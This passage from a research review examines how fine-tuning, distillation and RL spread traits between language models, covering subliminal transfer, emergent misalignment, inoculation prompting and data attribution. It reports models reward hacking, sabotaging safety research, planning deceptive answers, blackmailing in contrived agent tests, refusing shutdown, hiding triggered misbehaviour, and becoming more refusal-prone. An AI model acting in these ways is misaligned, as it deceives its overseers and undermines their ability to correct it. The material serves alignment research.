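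| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the students reproduced most of the difference. Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the students' gap by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on the knowledge test. Unlike in the number experiments, a large gap remained, so other parts of the text must carry some of the disposition.

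Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' answers before training, and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in all nine pairings of rewriter and student. Students acquired the disposition even when they wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored it.

The gap compares students of two teachers trained in opposite directions, so it is larger than the effect of one unusual teacher. Students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 45.6% and 44.7% on harm avoidance. Students of the harm-accepting teacher scored lower than these, by 14.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.6 for Granite. Teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and their three Granite students hardly differed. The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on how often students complied with plainly harmful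 requests. Students picked up a particular way of weighing harm against results, and those of harm-avoiding teachers also became more cautious when only property was at stake.

The theorem can't explain these results, because the models started from different weights. The answers also carry more information than number lists, and a teacher's choice of words may reveal its priorities in ways any language model can pick up. Whatever the explanation, a developer who checked only that the training answers were correct and harmless would have approved both datasets.

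### Ten generations

Models increasingly train on the output of models that were trained on model output. Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts in such a chain. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that expressed a love of owls, then had each copy write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these sequences and wrote new ones for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations.

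The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions that asked them to choose an animal. Averaged over three chains, the rate of owl mentions was 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the large first drop, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average, and the decline slowed. Ten generations can't show whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

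These three chains probably overstate how well a trait survives. Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed and mentioned owls equally often, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left the first student little to train on, and the trait disappeared.

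With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the direction of the original owl-loving teachers, by 26% to 29% as much as the teachers' own. Vo and colleagues then measured how a tenth-generation student's activations differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original model. The modified model named owls in 18.9% of answers under the same empty prompt. The students had kept something that could produce the behaviour, even though they did not show it themselves.

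### Which conditions make transfer likely?

How strongly a trait transfers depends on the model, and nobody has explained why. Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, less in a Gemma model, and almost none in Ministral-8B, whether the training data was number sequences or chess moves. Yet Ministral-8B did shift towards its teacher in the imprinting experiment, so resistance to one kind of data doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Limiting the teacher to single digits made transfer stronger, although the researchers had expected fewer possible answers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

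The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on data from one teacher changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of another answer, usually a similar one, rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". All the students had the same starting weights as their teacher and were trained with rank-8 LoRA.

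More data makes the transferred trait more specific. With 1,000 examples, Dong and colleagues found that only 2 of 16 animal preferences stood out above all the alternatives, and a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, 14 of the 16 stood out. A small pilot run could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on, or show the wrong one.

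When the training data is meaningless, such as numbers, a trait is most likely to pass from teacher to student if the two models share starting weights, the student trains on at least 10,000 independent samples or the teacher's full output probabilities, and the student is then used with the same system prompt it had in training. Different starting weights protect much less against this transfer when the teacher writes ordinary prose.

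## How does the training method change what the data teaches?

Tang and Yen found that a student model can acquire its teacher's disposition even when the student writes the training text itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the same teacher in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then used it to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student imitated the teacher's responses. In off-policy distillation, it matched the teacher's full probabilities for each next token in those responses. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses, and the teacher supplied only the likelihood of each token the student chose.

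All three methods passed misalignment to the students. Both kinds of distillation transferred about the same amount, and more than SFT did. Askin and colleagues then kept the teacher fixed and changed the material it supervised, for example to mathematics problems or to responses by another model. This affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the misalignment still appeared most on the kind of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) that the teacher had learned to do badly. Filtering the teacher's text can't stop on-policy transfer, because the student never trains on that text.

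### Six training objectives

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, varied the training objective while keeping the model, the subject matter and the optimiser settings the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless material (school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity) with rank-16 LoRA and budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The objectives were:

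- SFT.
- DPO.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds an SFT term to a preference term.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting, which here added a request for some bad behaviour to half of the prompts.

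The paper gives the ORPO loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

DPO has only a term like ORPO's second, which depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Suppose training moves log p(y⁺) from −10 to −20 and log p(y⁻) from −12 to −25. The gap grows from 2 to 5, so the DPO loss falls, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely. ORPO's first term would rise by 10, which discourages this drift.

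With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives hardly differed in safety. With 400,000 or more, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements typical of the "Dark Triad" (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), while ORPO and KL-regularised models showed no significant change. Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often five standard jailbreaks got harmful help from the models (the attack success rate). At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with ORPO had a rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems, while those trained with inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

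The paper's claim about jailbreaks is stronger than the averages over all budgets support. On mathematics, SFT had the second-lowest attack success rate (8.5%) and KL regularisation the highest (11.5%). On the other three subjects, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The data also differed between objectives, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as the rejected ones and SFT used no unsafe responses. The cleanest comparison is between SFT and KL regularisation on the Dark Triad statements, because they used the same examples with different losses.

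### Small adapters and long runs

A fine-tuning method also limits how much of the network can change, but emergent misalignment needs very little room. A rank-1 LoRA adapter adds a single product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

$$W' = W + s\, b\, a^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\, b$$

For any input x, a rank-1 adapter can move the output only along the direction b, by an amount that depends on x. If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter has 8,192 numbers to learn. Domingues and colleagues list single rank-1 adapters among the setups in which earlier studies found emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, and again with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The rank-1 result fits the evidence that a few directions in the activations control the behaviour.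 Researchers still dispute how rank affects subliminal learning.

A low-rank adapter limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not how far they can move in each one. The rank-1 adapter used a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for the rank-32 version, so the fact that one direction is enough does not mean that a tiny change is enough.

The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examined checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average, but with medical training data it prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment on other subjects grows as the training loss falls,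 so stopping early may help partly because the model learns the bad task less well.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported a comparison on much larger models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT mixture. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL and other stages. The tests covered:

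- choices in single-prompt alignment dilemmas, and signs that the model knew it was in a test;
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe responses to harmful ones;
- cheating on a programming task, in which the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit;
- various behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout. Contrary to its expectations, the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It warned against applying the result to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

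Automatic raters scored the responses, and the team thinks many of the positives on user prompts were false. False positives make models look more alike. If two models misbehave in 1% and 2% of responses and the rater also flags 5% of the good responses, the measured rates are about 6.0% and 6.9%, so a twofold difference almost disappears. SFT could also pass on dispositions that RL had created if models that had been through RL wrote some of the SFT examples.

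### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines its side effects. The researchers told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompts or through synthetic documents, and then trained it by RL on Anthropic's own coding tasks, which had loopholes. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In the interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans said that such a model, working as a coding agent on safety research in a real codebase, tried to sabotage the work. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes wrote that its real goal was reward and planned to give the user a more acceptable answer.

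Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Claude's weights and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then on 100,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Next, they ran RL on programming-contest problems in which all three hacks worked. The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for using the right response format.

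Both Olmo models learned to hack, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows rates of misaligned behaviour for the Olmo models. The last column leaves out the Frame Colleague test, which accounts for most of the average.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65.0% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
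| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 3.8% |

As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-weight model was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the evidence for the smaller model was weaker because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. Training on the documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any RL, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiments. When the prompts described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is easy to reproduce, but the broad misalignment that follows from it is inconsistent.

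### Good behaviour that spreads

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether RL can spread good behaviour too in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, 2026). They defined fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve fields, each with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a warehouse engineer wants to push a cosmetic firmware update to 620 robots before a visit, and a good response limits the update to a few robots on their chargers. The researchers replaced 5% of the normal RL mixture with this data, and trained a baseline model on the normal mixture alone with the same amount of computation.

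The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on the standard emergent misalignment questions rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance.

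The most informative control kept the conversations and changed only the reward. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following significantly improved none. The model therefore learned different dispositions from the same prompts, depending on what was rewarded.

Some of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. On the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, much smaller than the overall average.

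RL may also make good behaviour harder to remove. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the RL-trained model's score on the misalignment questions by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before RL. Since the comparison model had no RL, Jagadeesh and colleagues can't say whether the protection comes from the trait data or from long RL in general.

### Do the SFT and RL findings conflict?

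The Gemini result suggests that RL hardly changes dispositions, whereas the Anthropic and OpenAI studies show it changing them widely. The preference-training formula in the first section may reconcile these findings. Under that formula, RL changes a disposition when the reward favours it, and leaves it as pretraining and SFT produced it when showing it earns the same reward as not showing it. The Gemini models may therefore have changed little because their rewards rarely favoured particular dispositions. The formula applies only to the prompts used in training, so the spread to other subjects still needs an explanation, such as persona selection or ease of learning.

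The controls in the RL studies support this account. OpenAI's conversations had no significant effect when RL rewarded general helpfulness, and the clearest misalignment in the UK reproduction appeared only when the hacks earned reward. But both controls compare one kind of RL with another, so they do not show that ordinary RL preserves what a model learned in SFT. The Gemini comparison tests that directly, and its programming task is relevant to reward hacking. If production RL had taught Gemini to cheat, as Anthropic's models learned to do, the production models should have cheated more than the SFT-only ones.

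The studies also had different aims. Anthropic told its models about the hacks and used environments where the hacks worked, and OpenAI chose its rewards to produce good behaviour. Those two studies show what RL can do, while Google DeepMind measured what one developer's RL did. Similar scores can also hide differences, because most of the Gemini tests used single prompts, and Anthropic's models looked aligned in chat while misbehaving as agents. A direct test would be to train the SFT-only Gemini models using RL with known loopholes and then repeat the measurements.

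### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from flawed data without changing the responses in that data. The prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the request is removed when the model is used. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

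Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising, so training has less to change. When the next token in a training example has probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A Spanish word with a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt gets a push of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, about twenty times weaker. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them. Persona selection leads to a similar prediction, as it did for the security-class control.

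Tan and colleagues applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment in each case, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction worded almost the same as an effective one, but without the mention of errors in the code, didn't work. In another experiment, the instruction depended on an invented association, such as a character named Bob who speaks Spanish, and worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association.

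*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on code that cheats its tests, misleading restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics and toxic forum replies. With two of the four inoculation prompts, a Qwen model trained entirely on cheating code wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, but choosing prompts this way failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

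### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may keep the unwanted behaviour and show it only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The facts shared a formatting instruction. When the prompt included that instruction, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, but with the training prompt the rate was close to 100%.

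Other prompts triggered the behaviour too. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", led to substantial rates of identifying as Hitler. In models inoculated against insecure code, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, though they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A developer who tested only the exact training prompt would miss these triggers.

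Misalignment comes back less when the training data resembles what the model would have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. With prompts that were only similar or opposite in meaning, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the training prompt, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned after training on ordinary answers, 6.3% after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% with the reasoning included.

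These differences may explain why the method worked better in Anthropic's RL, where models trained on their own attempts, with reasoning. It reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. That reduction was measured without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't rule out hidden triggers. When Anthropic instead rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and trained on them with SFT, misalignment remained, especially in tests of agents. The UK reproduction is too noisy to help. When a reader pointed out that the prompt inviting the model to hack had the highest average misalignment, Golechha and colleagues replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

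Inoculation prompting did not reduce the Dark Triad shift in the comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues. The training answers were correct solutions to ordinary problems, so they didn't show the behaviour that the prompts asked for.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a set of weights, a LoRA adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns from data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. This works for traits that a prompt can't draw out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it, or a cipher the model doesn't know. In one experiment, a model trained on French text in such a cipher learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher.

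Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the wanted trait. Variants that learned when to apply the first adapter preserved more of the wanted trait but left more triggers. Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals are too wide to establish how large the overall improvement is. KL regularisation, which had prevented the Dark Triad shift, did worst overall, probably because it penalises all change, including the change a developer wants.

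## Can a behaviour be predicted from training data or traced back to it?

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer knows which behaviour to suppress. Often nobody notices an unwanted behaviour until training is finished, and the developer then has to find which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of examples caused it. Researchers call this task training data attribution. Predicting a model's behaviour from its dataset would let a developer fix the data before training.

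### The counterfactual

Anyone who says that a set of examples caused a behaviour is making a claim about a second model, trained in the same way but without those examples. Let D be the full dataset, S a subset of it, and M_D the model trained on D. The effect of S on a behaviour B is

$$\Delta_B(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[E_B(M_D)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[E_B(M_{D\setminus S})\big]$$

where E_B is the average score defined in the first section and D∖S is the dataset with S taken out. The outer averages run over random seeds. If models trained on everything flatter the user in 30% of replies, and models trained without S do so in 12%, the effect of S is 18 percentage points.

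To measure directly how a training example affects a model's behaviour, researchers must retrain the model without it. Testing 10,000 examples one at a time would take 10,000 extra training runs, and the effect of any single example would usually be smaller than the difference between models trained with different random seeds. Researchers therefore use one trained model to estimate the effects and retrain only to check the estimates.

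### Influence functions

The classic estimate comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. They imagine giving one example z slightly more weight in training, by an amount ε, and calculate where the model's weights would settle. At the end of training the average loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. The extra weight on z tilts the loss, and the model's weights move until the rising loss on the rest of the data balances the tilt. Multiplying that movement by the sensitivity of the behaviour to each weight gives the influence of z:

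$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

- θ* stands for the trained weights.
- L(z, θ*) is the loss on example z, and its gradient ∇L lists how fast that loss changes with each weight.
- f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply, and ∇f is its gradient.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction.

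Adding a second copy of z to a dataset of N examples changes f by about I_f(z)/N, and deleting z changes f by about −I_f(z)/N.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The gradient of the loss on a training example z is (−2, −1), and f rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. Dividing each part of the gradient by the matching curvature and reversing the sign gives a weight change of (0.5, 2), so the influence of z on f is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. With 10,000 training examples, the predicted rise in f from one more copy of z is 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025. The gradient is larger for the first weight, but 80% of the predicted effect comes through the second, because moving that weight raises the loss on the rest of the data less.

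Koh and Liang checked influence estimates against actual retraining on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The derivation of these estimates assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions were true of that classifier, but neither holds for a language model.

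Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. For a large network, their formula approximates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on z, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs. The counterfactual above instead removes z from the whole training run. Grosse and colleagues expect the estimate to miss reorganisations inside a network during training, and they did not test how well it matches real training.

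In one test, Grosse and colleagues ranked pretraining texts by their estimated influence on a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a story in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers concluded that such role-play comes from imitating similar passages, not from sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was spread over many texts. However, they could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they studied only pretraining.

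Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that the method performed poorly in most of their settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian term and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

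### Checking attributions by retraining

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test responses were misaligned. Because a judge's score has no gradient, they sampled responses from the fine-tuned model and weighted each response's gradient by how far its score lay from the average for that question. They then removed training examples according to estimated influence and retrained the model, with 12 runs per condition.

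Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. So the scores do contain information, but removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the misalignment rate by only a ninth.

Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. Carefully chosen 5% subsets produced between about 20% and 60% misalignment. This range is partly due to differences in how well the models learned the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. *Concept Influence* (2026), which ranked examples from four datasets by their effect on evil and sycophantic behaviour,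 also reports that examples of the same kind differ in how strongly they affect behaviour. An example's influence also depends partly on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model family helped to filter data for another, but less well than scores from the same model.

Methods that compare activations instead of gradients take less compute. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied the preference training of OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model. They found that the trained model complied with dangerous requests when the user added harmless formatting instructions. To trace this behaviour, they measured how the model's activations shifted on prompts that showed it, then ranked preference pairs by how closely their activation differences matched the direction of that shift. The method extends the use of persona vectors to find data tied to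 a character, as Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* explains. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it by 78%. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so the result shows that attribution can sometimes find the cause of an unplanned fault in a real training set.

### When deleting examples changes nothing

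Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and any 3,000 of them are enough to give a model some trait. Deleting any 7,000 examples leaves 3,000, so the trait survives. By the definition above, every set of up to 7,000 examples has an effect of zero, although the dataset as a whole is responsible for the trait. An attribution method could estimate these effects perfectly and still not show the developer which examples to remove.

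In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a midtrained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its normal SFT data, and chose seven habits that became more common. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activation differences, a probe and an LLM judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Refusal was the only habit that fell clearly more than it did when they removed examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less.

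The same methods worked on a planted cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, ranked all 12,000 for misalignment, and removed the top half:

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
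| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so the method that finds more risky examples isn't necessarily better at finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment. The table also rules out the simplest explanation for the main result, that the methods don't work at all.

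Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits existed before SFT, as parts of an assistant character the model picked up from midtraining data. On that view, almost any chat-like training brings out the whole character. Their evidence is that training on coding problems alone produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, though it did not increase refusals. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had been through pretraining but not midtraining. Their small-scale setup limits the conclusion, because the model trained on the 1% sample gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. Some of the measured difference between the models before and after SFT was therefore a difference in the ability to stay on task.

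### Swapping the teacher

If deletion is a poor test, a developer can change who wrote the responses. Google DeepMind developed this idea in June 2026 under the name "post-training diffing", in a follow-up to its finding that SFT causes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The team studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and that other models lacked:

- Doubting the date. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and a judge records how often it doubts that the year really is 2026.
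- Blackmail. In a highly contrived test, the model acts as an agent that can use damaging personal information as leverage.
- Negative emotion. The user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

Filtering the SFT data had worked surprisingly poorly against such traits, and the team listed possible reasons. The filter might miss mild examples. The data might carry a subliminal signal or imply a character that has the trait. The prompts might leave the behaviour unspecified, so that the model falls back on its pretraining. Pretraining might also fix the trait regardless of the later data.

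To separate these, the team compared two training pipelines, one that produces the traits (Gemini 3 Flash) and one that doesn't (Olmo 3). It trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash four times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, changing only the source of the responses. One run used Olmo's original responses, which came from two other reasoning models. The other three used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one model per run.

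The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original responses. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the responses were the main cause, and pretraining had not fixed these two traits. Students of Kimi and GLM also moved towards their teachers' behaviour. However, students doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more, so they were not simply copying them.

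The pattern was different for negative emotion, which fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's and hardly depended on which teacher wrote the responses. Pretraining also seemed to matter, since an Olmo model trained on the same data scored lower than Gemini. The team could not tell whether Gemini's own SFT prompts fail to constrain this behaviour or include exchanges that teach frustration. In either case, three traits of one model had at least two kinds of cause, which is evidence against the idea that the student simply learns to be Gemini.

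The team then looked for the responsible prompts. It used a judge to pick out groups, such as the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date and the 540 where a response involved role-play. For each group it did four training runs. Two runs used one teacher's responses to the prompts in the group and the other teacher's responses to all other prompts. The other two left out the group and used a single teacher's responses to the remaining prompts.

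Whether the trained model doubted the date depended on whether Gemini or Olmo had written the responses to the date prompts. The trait appeared when Gemini wrote those responses and Olmo wrote all the others, and it disappeared when the sources were swapped. Role-play prompts affected blackmail in the same way. But when the rest of the data came from Gemini, deleting either group of prompts had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

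A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to doubt the date is the average of what its training responses imply, with a weight of 10 for each of 700 responses that mention dates and 0.5 for each of the other 9,300. If all of them come from a teacher whose manner implies a 60% rate, the student's rate is 60%. Deleting the 700 leaves the average of the rest, which is still 60%. Replacing them with responses that imply a rate of 0% gives

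$$\frac{9{,}300 \times 0.5 \times 60\%}{9{,}300 \times 0.5 + 700 \times 10} \approx 24\%$$

When examples are deleted, the remaining ones determine the behaviour, whereas replacing them adds evidence for a different behaviour in the situations that matter most.

The team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the student and the Gemini teacher started from different weights. That excludes the kind of transfer the theorem covers, but Tang and Yen found that a disposition can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose, so a signal in the wording remains possible. The groups of prompts were also guesses, and almost all of them affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset increased it, so blackmail may have many sufficient causes in the data. Olmo was an imperfect comparison for blackmail, because it almost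 never noticed the opportunity and may have been too weak to take it.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy used public models to reproduce the main contrast. The teacher was a Gemma model that blackmails in nearly every run of the test. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's responses to 20,000 Olmo prompts and in 25.8% of 450 runs afterwards. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing the responses with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails gave a rate of 8.7%. The effect did not appear in a smaller pretrained student, whose rate stayed at or below 1%.

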